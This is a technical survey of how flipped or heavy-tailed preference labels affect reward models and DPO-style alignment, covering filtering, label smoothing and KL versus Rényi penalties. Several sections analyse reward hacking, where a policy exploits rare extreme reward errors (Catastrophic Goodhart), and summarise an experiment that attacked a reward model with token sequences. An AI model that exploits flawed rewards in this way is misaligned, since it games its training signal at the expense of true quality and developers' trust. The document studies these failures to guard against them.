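### Do larger models memorise more of the flips?

Larger models may learn more of the wrong labels because they have more room to store individual ones. The results from Shen and colleagues partly support this. On HH-RLHF, flipped labels did far more damage to Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters than to the two smaller models. But they did the least damage to the chat version of Llama 2, which is just as large and had already had preference training, partly on HH-RLHF itself.

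In newer experiments, larger models mostly tolerate flipped labels better. In Wu's tests, Gemma tolerated about twice the flip rate of DeBERTa before its margins halved, although the two differ in architecture as well as size. Im and Li compared more closely related models on statements that express or reject a given attitude, such as a desire to remove safety precautions. Llama-3.2-3B was the least robust to flips, Llama-3.1-8B did better, and the instruction-tuned version of the 8B model did best. The distance between the average representations of the two kinds of statement increased in the same order (3.3, 5.1 and 7.2), which suggests that a model depends less on correct labels when it already separates the examples well.

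The errors of Wu's models also show little sign of memorisation. As more labels were flipped, the models made fewer confident correct predictions on test pairs, but the number of confident wrong predictions did not rise. The models did rely more on superficial cues, with the correlation between a reply's length and its score rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped.

Wu's models trained on each pair only once, however, which leaves little opportunity to memorise it. Im and Li trained for two passes, and their theory deliberately excludes long training. Gao and colleagues tried stronger dropout, a standard guard against memorisation that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but it made the policies significantly worse. These studies measured performance on held-out pairs, which is only indirect evidence of memorisation. A direct test would count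 how many flipped training pairs each model reproduces after one, two or ten passes.

### Does filtering the data help?

Developers can change the loss to tolerate flipped labels, or try to remove the bad labels before training. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) both report that modified losses beat ordinary DPO on randomly flipped labels.

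Gao and colleagues removed pairs whose outputs differed only slightly according to the gold model. This worked well against Bradley-Terry and Gaussian noise, where errors concentrate on close pairs. A confidence threshold of 0.8 consistently improved results even though it discarded more than half the data, while a threshold of 0.99 left too little data to learn from. The filter did not help against random flips, because they were just as common among clear pairs as among close ones.

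That failure is specific to filters based on how close a pair is. A filter that flags labels contradicting a good reward model should catch many random flips, especially on clear pairs, where a contradiction is stronger evidence that the label is wrong. But a good enough reward model is hard to find, since a developer who already had a gold-standard one would not need the labels.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on the errors already present in HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and HelpSteer2. Yeh and Li cleaned each dataset, trained Llama3-8B on it with DPO and scored the trained model's answers with a separate reward model. The most consistent method removed every pair whose label contradicted the majority vote of six public reward models. On HH-RLHF it raised the average score from 6.00 to 7.29. Many other methods did worse than no cleaning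 on at least one dataset. On UltraFeedback, for instance, removing the pairs with the lowest margins reduced the average score at every level tried, from 10% to 40% of the data.

Removing suspect pairs usually worked better than reversing their labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removal by majority vote raised the score from 6.32 to 8.48, but reversal lowered it to 3.18. Yeh and Li read 50 of the pairs rejected by majority vote in HelpSteer2 and found many vague prompts, including plain greetings and requests that lacked necessary information. Reversing a label can't fix a vague prompt, and some of the rejected labels were already correct.

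Reversal can still help when most of the suspect labels are wrong. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a model disputed, about 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a set of Reddit summaries. On both datasets, DPO then improved more over its starting model than it did with the original labels. Yeh and Li also found that reversing labels by majority vote improved the result on HH-RLHF, to 7.01.

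These gains suggest that bad pairs in existing datasets do harm, but they don't show how much of that harm comes from wrong labels. Removing a pair also removes its prompt and both answers, and the reward model that scores the results may have the same biases as the six that voted. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without known correct labels, they can't count the errors each method found or the good labels it threw away.

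## Why can heavy-tailed noise do more harm than ordinary noise?

Heavy-tailed noise does the most harm when training uses the size of a score. A binary label records only which of two perceived scores is higher, so an enormous disturbance can produce only one wrong label. If developers train on the noisy scores instead, the same disturbance can outweigh every other score in its group. The learned reward can also contain extreme errors, and policy training can steer the model toward them, but this is a different problem from noisy labels.

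### Wrong labels on easy pairs

Bradley-Terry choices correspond to logistic noise on the score difference, with a scale of 1 in the derivation given by *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026). For a fair comparison with Gaussian and Cauchy noise, suppose the annotator perceives the true gap plus some noise, and scale each kind of noise so that a pair with a true gap of 1 gets the wrong label 26.9% of the time, as under Bradley-Terry. This takes a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.62, or a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 1.13. For the Cauchy case,

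flip rate = ½ − arctan(gap / 1.13) / π.

The last column of the table gives the gap that a Bradley-Terry learner would infer from the Cauchy labels.

| True gap | Flip rate, Gaussian | Flip rate, logistic | Flip rate, Cauchy | Inferred gap, Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.9% | 37.8% | 36.7% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 26.9% | 26.9% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 11.9% | 16.3% | 1.63 |
| 3 | 3.2% | 4.7% | 11.4% | 2.05 |
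| 5 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 7.1% | 2.58 |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 0.005% | 3.6% | 3.30 |

On close pairs the three columns barely differ, and Cauchy noise causes slightly fewer errors. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) treats Gaussian and Bradley-Terry noise as nearly interchangeable once suitably scaled, which is reasonable for most pairs. Cauchy noise differs because its errors persist on easy pairs. At a gap of 5 it produces about ten times as many wrong labels as logistic noise and nearly 70 times as many as Gaussian noise. Doubling a large gap only halves the Cauchy flip rate, whereas the logistic rate falls exponentially and the Gaussian rate falls even faster.

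A learner that assumes Bradley-Terry noise can only attribute a 7% error rate to the two outputs being fairly close in quality, so it infers a gap of 2.6 where the true gap is 5. Beyond that point, each doubling of the true gap adds only about 0.7 to the inferred one. A smaller β can largely make up for random flips, but not for this compression. Halving β would in effect raise the inferred gap of 2.6 to about 5, while also raising a correctly inferred gap of 1 to 2.

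Cauchy noise preserves the order of outputs that annotators compare directly. Because the noise is symmetric, the flip rate stays below one half at every gap, and the better output wins most of its comparisons. But the learner can misorder outputs that are compared only indirectly. Suppose output A is better than C by 10, B is better than D by 3, and D is better than C by 3. If annotators label only these three pairs, the learner puts A 3.30 above C and B 2.05 + 2.05 = 4.10 above C. It therefore ranks B over A, although A's true lead over C is 10 and B's is only 6. Labels on all six possible pairs would fix this. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) describes a least-squares projection that finds the Bradley-Terry scores closest to the observed log-odds, and with all six pairs that projection ranks A first. But a reward model has to score many outputs that no annotator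 compared directly, so it depends heavily on indirect comparisons.

One could also learn the curve from the data instead of assuming its shape. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) keeps one score per competitor but fits the link between score gaps and win rates as a series of line segments that never slope downwards. With enough comparisons, such a curve could follow the slow Cauchy decline.

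Heavy tails in binary labels probably don't do much extra harm if the overall error rate stays the same. In the T5 experiments by Gao and colleagues, random flips did about as much harm as Bradley-Terry or Gaussian noise at equal error rates. Random flips are the extreme case of errors that persist on easy pairs, because they are equally likely however wide the gap between the two responses. If moving errors from close pairs to easy ones did great damage by itself, random flips should have done clearly more harm. But this evidence comes from one small model trained with DPO.

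### How hard a gross error pulls

The compression comes from the logistic loss, which gives nearly full weight to a label that contradicts a confident prediction. If the model correctly scores an easy pair 5 points apart, a correct label gets a gradient weight of 0.007 and a wrong label gets 0.993.

Under logistic noise, only about 0.7% of labels are wrong at this gap, so the total pulls from correct and wrong labels cancel and the margin stays at 5. Under Cauchy noise, 7.1% are wrong, and at a margin of 5 they together pull about 11 times as hard as the correct ones. Training therefore shrinks the margin until the pulls balance, at 2.58. Even there, each wrong label pushes the model in the wrong direction at nearly full strength, so easy pairs keep disturbing training at a late stage, when they should contribute almost nothing.

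Under the logistic loss, wrong labels on easy pairs get the most weight in the gradient, but the difference is small. A wrong label gets a weight of 0.62 on a pair with a margin of 0.5 and 0.99 on a pair with a margin of 5, which is only 1.6 times as much. No label can get more than twice the weight of a label on a pair about which the model is undecided.

Wang (2025) argues in *ADPO* that under Cauchy or similar noise, occasional outliers dominate training and cause "catastrophic gradient drift". This doesn't hold for binary labels, because a perceived gap of −1,000 produces the same label as a perceived gap of −1, and so has the same effect on training.

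As an alternative, Wang proposes computing a soft label, σ(perceived gap), from the noisy scores so that uncertain pairs count for less. This is sensible for small disturbances, but a gross error can make a wrong label appear certain. If the true gap is 1 and the disturbance is −21, the perceived gap is −20 and the soft label is practically zero, which makes it a hard label for the wrong output. Some losses instead limit the influence of labels that conflict with the model's confident predictions.

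### Numerical scores as targets

Training can also use scores for a whole group of outputs. In one version of Wang's method, the policy learns to match a target distribution over the group, which it gets by applying the softmax function to the noisy scores:

target for output i = e^(score i) / sum of e^(score) over the group.

The formula can also divide the scores by a temperature, which is 1 here. Suppose four outputs have true scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and noise adds 11 to the lowest score.

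| Output | True score | Target from true scores | Noisy score | Target from noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 64.4% | 2 | 0.03% |
| B | 1 | 23.7% | 1 | 0.01% |
| C | 0 | 8.7% | 0 | 0.005% |
| D | −1 | 3.2% | 10 | 99.95% |

One bad score has given D, the worst output, nearly all of the target. The other three scores are still correct, and A's share is still about 2.7 times B's, but A, B and C together now make up 0.05% of the target. If the developer had turned the same noisy scores into binary labels for all six pairs, the three labels involving D would be wrong, but the other three would still give the correct order of A, B and C.

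Large negative disturbances do less damage than large positive ones. If A's score falls from 2 to −10, A drops out of the target, a serious loss because A was the best output. But B, C and D then get 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, so they stay in the right order. A negative disturbance on D would change almost nothing. Wang illustrates the problem with a score of −1,000 and describes the result as a collapse of the target distribution, but a negative outlier removes only the output it affects, while a positive one can remove all the others.

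Raising the temperature helps only to a point. At a temperature of 5, D's share in the example falls from 99.95% to 67%, but the target from the true scores also becomes nearly flat, with 33% for A and 18% for D. A noisy score of 50 instead of 10 would again give D almost all of the target.

Larger groups are also more likely to contain an outlier. With standard Cauchy noise on each score, about 3% of disturbances exceed +10, so about 12% of groups of four and 23% of groups of eight, the size Wang used, contain at least one. With standard Gaussian noise, disturbances that large practically never occur. To counter this, Wang compresses extreme scores with a kernel density estimate before applying the softmax.

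Even here, the damage from one outlier has a limit. The slope of this loss for each output is the difference between the policy's share and the target share, so one ruined group can't outweigh thousands of good ones. A reward model trained to predict numerical ratings with squared error has no such limit.

### How a KL penalty can fail

The KL-penalised policy described earlier uses the same exponential as the softmax. It multiplies each output's original probability by e^(reward/β), so an output whose reward is far too high can end up with most of the policy's probability, as D did in the target. Here the error is the gap between an output's learned reward and its true value, whatever caused that gap.

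The KL penalty is supposed to contain such errors, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that it can fail to do so. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They write the learned reward, or proxy reward, as

U = V + X,

where V is the true value of an output and X is the error. Their definition of a heavy tail is broader than the Cauchy example. It covers any distribution whose upper tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential curve.

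If the proxy reward of the reference policy's outputs has a heavy tail and a finite mean, then for any target reward and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit. It does this by making extremely high-scoring outputs slightly more common and leaving the probabilities of other outputs nearly unchanged.

For example, suppose that the chance of a reward above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1, so the average reward is 2. Rewards above 1,000 occur once in a million outputs and average 2,000. A policy that produces them once in a hundred outputs raises its average reward by about 20, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. A higher threshold allows the same gain at a lower divergence. Rewards above 100,000 average 200,000, so producing them once in 10,000 outputs also adds about 20, at a divergence of 0.001. With an exponential tail, rewards above 1,000 would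 be so rare that producing them once in a hundred outputs would add about 10 at a divergence of about 10, and a higher threshold would not reduce the divergence needed for the same gain.

In the first example, 99% of the policy's outputs come from the reference policy's ordinary range. If true value has a light tail, the remaining 1% can't raise the average true value much. So the proxy reward can grow without limit while true value ends up no higher than it started. This part of the argument doesn't require the error to be independent of true value.

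The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues say that ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, and true value might also improve. They consider failure more likely in two other set-ups. If the developer passes the average reward through a bounded function, the policy can gain only so much from reward and does better by staying close to the reference policy. If the developer caps the divergence instead, the policy can raise its reward further by making its rare extreme outputs more extreme, but to stay under the cap it must either produce them less often or give up quality in its other outputs. That loss of quality matters less to the policy once the average reward is large. A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this kind of failure, but it also distorts the goal if true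 value has a heavy tail, as profits from share trading do.

They prove a more hopeful result for light-tailed errors. If the error is independent of true value, both have light tails and true value has no upper limit, true value grows without bound as the penalty is relaxed. Independence is a strong assumption, and without it optimisation can fail even when errors are light-tailed. In one of their counterexamples, the error is Gaussian for outputs of middling value and zero for all others, and selecting for very high proxy reward brings no gain in true value. Yano and Ishibashi (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach a similar conclusion about choosing the highest-scoring of N answers. Even with Gaussian scores, wrong answers can be selected most often if their scores vary more than those of correct answers, despite having a lower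 average.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's on the Llama texts were roughly Gaussian. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous because they included an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but random tokens are a poor substitute for text from a real reference policy.

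Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a distribution, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and the Llama model had almost no chance of writing it. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward at a KL divergence of 13, whereas the theorem describes large gains at a small divergence. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and both tests measured the whole reward because the error can't be observed separately.

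More recent evidence comes from best-of-N selection, which doesn't involve KL training. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out how the quality of the selected answer changes as N grows, assuming that true value is bounded and the error is independent of it. With Gaussian errors, quality keeps improving. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off. With Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, it eventually falls back to that of a random answer.

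The harm can take a large number of candidates to appear. The tail of a Student-t distribution gets lighter as a parameter called its degrees of freedom increases. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality clearly fell at 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom but was still rising at 30. A mildly heavy tail may therefore do no harm at the amount of search a developer uses in practice.

Gui and colleagues then tested 13 real reward models on five tasks with answers that a program can check, using 32 candidate answers per question. In six of the 65 model-task pairs, the highest-scoring eighth of answers was worse than average, and all six were in code generation. This looks more like dependent error than independent heavy-tailed noise. With the kinds of independent noise they analyse, the highest scores would be uninformative and the answers that received them would be of average quality, but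 these models tended to prefer wrong programs. One of the six pairs involved a Starling model with 7 billion parameters. Kwa and colleagues measured roughly Gaussian scores for Starling 7B-alpha on general text, but such scores give little assurance about how a model ranks code.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) found that the tails of reward scores vary considerably from prompt to prompt, but it uses "heavy tail" in a different sense. It first rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, then calls a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum. A heavy tail in this sense doesn't show whether rare, enormous errors occur.

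### A penalty that reacts to extremes

If KL is too lenient towards rare extremes, a developer can try a stricter measure of distance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose the Rényi divergence. For an order α above 1 it is

log(average of (π / π_ref)^α over the reference policy's outputs) / (α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches KL as α approaches 1. For larger α, it increases far more when a policy makes a few outputs much more likely. In the 1/t² example, the two policies that gain 20 points have KL divergences of 0.08 and 0.001, but their Rényi divergences of order 3 are about 6.9 and 9.2. Moving further into the tail therefore increases the Rényi divergence, even though it reduces KL.

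Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits how far the average proxy reward can rise, if the chance of a deviation larger than t shrinks at least as fast as e^(−(t/K)^θ) for some positive K and θ. When θ is below 1, the tails can be heavier than exponential. The limit on reward grows with the 1/θ power of the divergence plus a constant, so heavier tails weaken the guarantee.

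The condition excludes power-law tails such as Cauchy, Student-t and the 1/t² example, because they shrink more slowly than the theorem allows for any θ. A Rényi limit still works for some of these. By Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on averages of products, an order above 2 is enough for a tail of 1/t², but no finite order is enough for Cauchy rewards, which have no finite average. The theorem also bounds only the proxy reward, so a policy could stay within the bound and still lose true value.

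In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model built from HH-RLHF labels. They made the scores heavy-tailed by raising the size of each one to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. They scored the results with a larger reward model, which they treated as the gold standard. With a KL penalty and the transformed rewards, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off.

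The transformation keeps all scores in the same order, so the reward model's accuracy doesn't change and best-of-N selection would choose the same answers. Policy training averages the sizes of rewards, and here the change in sizes alone made the difference. Measuring accuracy on held-out pairs therefore can't detect this risk.

In another experiment, heavy tails arose without any transformation. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to attack a Skywork reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, without the prompt. Under a KL penalty, the attacked model's scores developed a heavier upper tail, and the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4 reduced both effects.

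These results favour the Rényi penalty, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The penalty coefficient was 1 in every run, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL. Some of the extra stability may therefore come from a stronger penalty, which a developer could also get by increasing the KL coefficient. The gold scores also come from other reward models, and no humans checked them.

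### Do heavy-tailed labels cause heavy-tailed reward error?

Neither Kwa and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues show that heavy-tailed label noise produces the heavy-tailed reward error that defeats the KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues start from a reward that already contains error, which they attribute to limited data, human biases and other factors. Zhang and colleagues add the heavy tails after training the reward model, or induce them with an attack.

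For binary labels, the direct effect of heavy-tailed noise seems to be to give the learned reward a lighter tail than the true one. A Bradley-Terry learner with plenty of Cauchy-noise labels compresses large gaps, inferring 3.3 where the true gap is 10. Perfectly consistent labels are in one respect riskier, because the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Occasional wrong labels on easy pairs stop this growth.

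That argument applies only to outputs similar to those annotators have judged. Extreme reward errors are more likely on unfamiliar text, such as the token sequences in the attack on the Skywork model, and can occur even if every label is correct. Label noise might make these errors worse by teaching the model misleading features, but testing this would require training reward models on the same pairs with different kinds of noise and comparing their errors on a policy's outputs.

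The link is more plausible for reward models that learn from numerical ratings. Under squared error, a few very large rating mistakes can greatly shift the model's scores because the loss doesn't compress them. A fixed rating scale prevents most of this by limiting the size of each mistake, so a rating on a scale from 1 to 100 can be off by at most 99 points.

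## Does label smoothing help?

Label smoothing treats every label as, say, 90% certain. This stops a model from becoming overconfident and limits the harm from a memorised wrong label. But it adds to the shrinkage that random flips cause. A related loss, rDPO, undoes the shrinkage on average, but only if the developer knows the flip rate and can tolerate noisier training.

### Adding or subtracting the reversed loss

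Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary loss on a label, so that ℓ(−m) is the loss on the reversed label. With ε as the flip rate that the developer assumes, the two methods are

cDPO loss = (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m)

rDPO loss = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

Eric Mitchell, one of the developers of DPO, proposed cDPO in a note in 2023. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues designed rDPO so that the flips cancel on average. Suppose the correct label has margin m. With probability 1 − ε the dataset records it correctly, and with probability ε it records the reverse. Averaging the bracket over these two cases gives

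[(1 − ε)² − ε²] · ℓ(m) = (1 − 2ε) · ℓ(m),

because the ℓ(−m) terms cancel. Dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves ℓ(m), the loss on the correct label.

Take a pair on which annotators prefer A with probability 0.9, and flip 20% of the labels. As derived earlier, 74% of the recorded labels then favour A. A flexible model with many labels settles where its predicted probability equals the total weight on "A wins":

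cDPO: 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644

rDPO: (0.8 × 0.74 − 0.2 × 0.26) / 0.6 = 0.90.

| Loss, with ε = 0.2 | Predicted probability | Margin | Gradient weight of a label | Variance from the labels, relative to DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.74 | 1.05 | σ(−m) | 1 |
| cDPO | 0.64 | 0.59 | σ(−m) − 0.20 | 0.36 |
| rDPO | 0.90 | 2.20 | σ(−m) + 0.33 | 2.8 |

On average, cDPO has the same effect as flipping another 20% of the labels at random, but it doesn't add the randomness of real flips. Its gradients also vary less than those of ordinary DPO. Compared with ordinary DPO, cDPO multiplies the gradient variance by (1 − 2ε)², and rDPO multiplies it by 1 / (1 − 2ε)².

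The extra variance of rDPO is clearest on an easy pair. Suppose annotators always prefer A, the model already scores A higher by 4 points, and 20% of the labels are flipped. Each correct label pushes the margin up with weight 0.35, and each wrong one pushes it down with weight 1.32. The average push is 0.8 × 0.35 − 0.2 × 1.32, or about 0.018, which is exactly what DPO would give on clean labels. But this average is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so it takes many labels to estimate it accurately.

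With few labels, the rDPO loss can have no minimum at any finite margin. In the first example, this happens in about one in ten datasets with 100 labels for the pair, because at least 80 of the labels favour A by chance. With a single label it always happens, because −ε · ℓ(−m) keeps falling as the margin grows. A model that can memorise individual pairs can therefore keep lowering the loss by widening their margins, even when the labels are wrong. The real benefit of smoothing is that it removes this incentive. Under cDPO with ε = 0.2, the loss on a single label is lowest at a margin of 1.39, so a model gains nothing by memorising a wrong label more strongly than that.

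There is also a third option, which is to use the probability of the recorded label directly:

loss = −log[ (1 − ε) · σ(m) + ε · σ(−m) ].

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues reject this loss as biased because its average over flips differs from the clean loss. Training with it still recovers the correct margin, so an unbiased loss isn't the only way to get unbiased margins. In the example, training settles where 0.2 + 0.6 · σ(m) = 0.74, which gives σ(m) = 0.9, as under rDPO. The loss also can't fall without limit, because the bracket never exceeds 1 − ε.

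Later papers don't always label the two formulas correctly. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025), for example, prints the cDPO formula under the name rDPO. Readers can check which formula a paper gives by looking at the sign in front of the reversed loss.

### What the 2024 results established

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues proved that the error in rDPO's fitted parameters is at most of order

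(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d / n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. The gap in true reward between the trained policy and the best one shrinks at the same rate if the data cover the outputs well. To reach a given quality, rDPO therefore needs about 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs on clean data, the same factor as for a close pair. The loss corrects the size of the margins, but it can't restore the information that flips destroy.

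The theorems rely on strong assumptions that labels flip at random, at a known rate below one half, and that true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The reward guarantee applies to log-linear policies, in which an output's log-probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features, as when a developer retrains only the last layer of a language model. The reference policy must also produce outputs that vary along every feature. For full neural networks, the bound on the parameter error contains a term that doesn't vanish however many labels there are. A hidden constant also grows exponentially with β times the largest score that the policy class allows. The theorems bound rDPO's error but don't prove that DPO or cDPO does worse on the same noisy labels.

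For a controlled test, the researchers had GPT-2 Large complete film reviews from the IMDb dataset, with the aim of making them positive. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, trained on 10,000 of them and flipped each label with probability 0.4. After 1,000 steps the average rewards were:

| Training | Ordinary loss, clean labels | Ordinary loss, 40% flipped | Smoothed | Corrected as in rDPO |
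|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The DPO results follow the order expected from the margins. The classifier decided every label before the flips, so 60% of the recorded labels favour the better review. DPO should settle at a margin of 0.41 and cDPO at 0.08, while rDPO has no finite optimum, like DPO on clean labels when the winner is certain. Overconfidence does little harm on this task, since a policy that writes only glowing reviews scores close to the maximum. A DPO run with a much smaller β might have closed much of the gap.

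Smoothing did help in the second row, even though Ray Chowdhury and colleagues describe the two sets of results as similar. It may have helped because it reduces a reward model's overconfident errors, which reinforcement learning exploits. But the difference of 0.09 may not be reliable, because individual outputs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.41 for the ordinary loss and 0.33 for the smoothed one.

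The second experiment used HH-RLHF without adding any flips. The researchers trained rDPO with assumed flip rates from 10% to 40%, found that 10% worked best and used the same rate for cDPO. They then measured how much each method raised the policy's win rate against the dataset's preferred replies. With GPT-2 Large as the policy and a Llama model as the judge, the improvement was 22.2% for DPO, 18.3% for cDPO and 24.3% for rDPO. With Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, it was 45.8% for DPO, 39.2% for cDPO and 51.2% for rDPO. cDPO, the method that uses label smoothing, came last both times. The comparison favours rDPO somewhat, because the assumed flip rate was tuned for rDPO alone.

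The newer comparison by Sun and colleagues looks better for smoothing, if their code matches their printed formula. They averaged results from two benchmarks on which a language model judges the answers. Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) averaged 42.0 with the method they call rDPO and 40.7 with DPO, while Mistral (7 billion) averaged 20.3 and 19.9. These differences are small. The reported error on one benchmark is more than one percentage point, and Mistral did slightly worse with smoothing on the other. The labels were also unusually consistent, because a reward model scored five answers to each prompt and the best and worst became the pair. Such data contain few random flips, so the comparison mostly tests whether smoothing reduces overconfidence and gives little information about whether it helps with noisy labels.

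### What if the assumed flip rate is wrong?

Let q be the share of recorded labels that favour A. The general formulas for the probability at which training settles are

cDPO: ε + (1 − 2ε) · q

rDPO: (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

In the example, q is 0.74 and the true flip rate is 20%. The table shows the result of assuming other rates, with margins in brackets.

| Assumed flip rate | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|
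| 0% | 0.74 (1.05) | 0.74 (1.05) |
| 10% | 0.69 (0.81) | 0.80 (1.39) |
| 20% | 0.64 (0.59) | 0.90 (2.20) |
| 25% | 0.62 (0.49) | 0.98 (3.89) |
| 26% or more | 0.62 or less (0.47 or less) | no finite optimum |

A wrong guess at the noise rate does little harm under cDPO, because it makes the margins somewhat larger or smaller, which a developer can largely offset with β. Under rDPO, a guess that is too low removes only part of the shrinkage but still leaves the model better calibrated than ordinary DPO, while a guess that is too high makes the margins grow too large, and eventually without limit.

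Overestimating the flip rate causes problems first on easy pairs. If annotators always prefer A and 20% of labels are flipped, then 20% of the recorded labels go against A. An assumed flip rate of 21% implies more flips than there are labels against A, so the loss keeps falling as the margin in A's favour grows. Training runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so the margins stay finite, but the policy can still move much further from the reference policy than the labels justify.

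This asymmetry may help explain why 10% smoothing worked best on HH-RLHF, where estimates of the share of wrong labels range from about 20% to 40%. Many of those errors are also on nearly tied pairs, where the Bradley-Terry model already allows for some errors, so only errors beyond the rate it predicts should count towards ε.

Ordinary validation is a poor way to choose the rate. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tuned it by accuracy on held-out labels, but all of these losses rank the outputs the same way when labels are plentiful, so accuracy can't distinguish them. Log loss on held-out labels is worse, because those labels contain flips too. The best prediction of a noisy label in the example is 0.74, so log loss would be lowest with no correction. A developer could instead mix in pairs with an obvious right answer and count the wrong labels. With 400 such pairs and a flip rate of 20%, the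 estimated rate would have a standard error of 2 percentage points. The estimate would apply to the other pairs only if flips are random.

### Giving each pair its own soft label

If some labels are more doubtful than others, it makes sense to smooth them more. But they are hard to identify, and all the main proposals from 2024 relied on the predictions of models trained on the same doubtful labels.

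In *Secrets of RLHF Part II*, Wang and colleagues averaged the margins from ten reward models for every pair in HH-RLHF and used those averages to decide which labels to change. They either reversed labels with low margins or smoothed those with negative average margins. An ordinary reward model reached its highest validation accuracy after about 4,500 steps and then got worse as it fitted the noise, whereas the models trained on altered labels stayed stable. Policies trained against those models also moved away from the reference policy at a steady pace, even without a KL penalty, while the policy trained against the ordinary model began to drift quickly. The researchers added that these benefits depend on correctly identifying the noisy pairs.

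The peer-reviewed version of that work, by Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, adds a soft label based on preference strength:

soft label = σ(average margin across the ten models).

For the three HH-RLHF examples described earlier, the average margins of −5.86, 0.0027 and 9.16 become soft labels of 0.003, 0.50 and 0.9999. The same formula reverses the first label, makes the second neutral and leaves the third almost unchanged. Uniform smoothing at 0.9 would still train the model towards the wrong answer on the first pair.

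With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the policy trained this way beat ordinary RLHF on 69 of 100 prompts that tested harmlessness and lost on 7. On helpfulness it won 24 and lost 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The soft labels may add little. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, the method won 55.3% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF, while simply reversing the most suspect labels won 55.2%. Average answer length also rose from 338 to 386 tokens, so a judge that favours long answers could account for part of the gain.

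The method fails when the ten models make the same mistake. Their average margin replaces the annotator's label entirely, so if all ten score long replies too highly, a correct label for a short reply becomes a confident soft label for the long one. Training ten reward models before the final one also takes a lot of compute.

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, asked how much smoothing a label should get in theory. With no smoothing, the gradient from one label is right on average but varies a lot. With a smoothing value of 0.5, it doesn't vary at all, because it no longer depends on the label, but then the model learns nothing. If annotators choose A with probability q, the value that minimises the expected squared error of the gradient is

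2q(1 − q).

This smoothing value is 0.5 for a tie, 0.18 when q = 0.9 and only 0.02 when q = 0.99. Since q is unknown for a single pair, CALS groups pairs by the model's confidence and sets each group's smoothing value to the share of labels that contradict the model's prediction. Computing these shares requires no additional passes through the model. In tests with language models of 7 and 15 billion parameters, both GPT-4 and a reward model scored the results of CALS above those of DPO. In the tests on the smaller model, they also scored CALS above DPO with uniform smoothing.

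CALS doesn't correct the bias either. Huang and colleagues show that when 90% of labels favour A, a model trained with CALS settles at a probability of 0.82 for A. In the running example, where flips have already reduced the share of labels favouring A from 0.9 to 0.74, it would settle at about 0.62, slightly below the value for cDPO.

The analysis also considers one label at a time, and Huang and colleagues note that it is hard to extend to larger batches. Averaging over a batch reduces variance without adding bias, so less smoothing is needed. If a batch contained 16 equivalent pairs with q = 0.9, the best smoothing value by the same calculation would be about 0.02 instead of 0.18. The case for heavy smoothing is therefore strongest for kinds of pairs that appear rarely.

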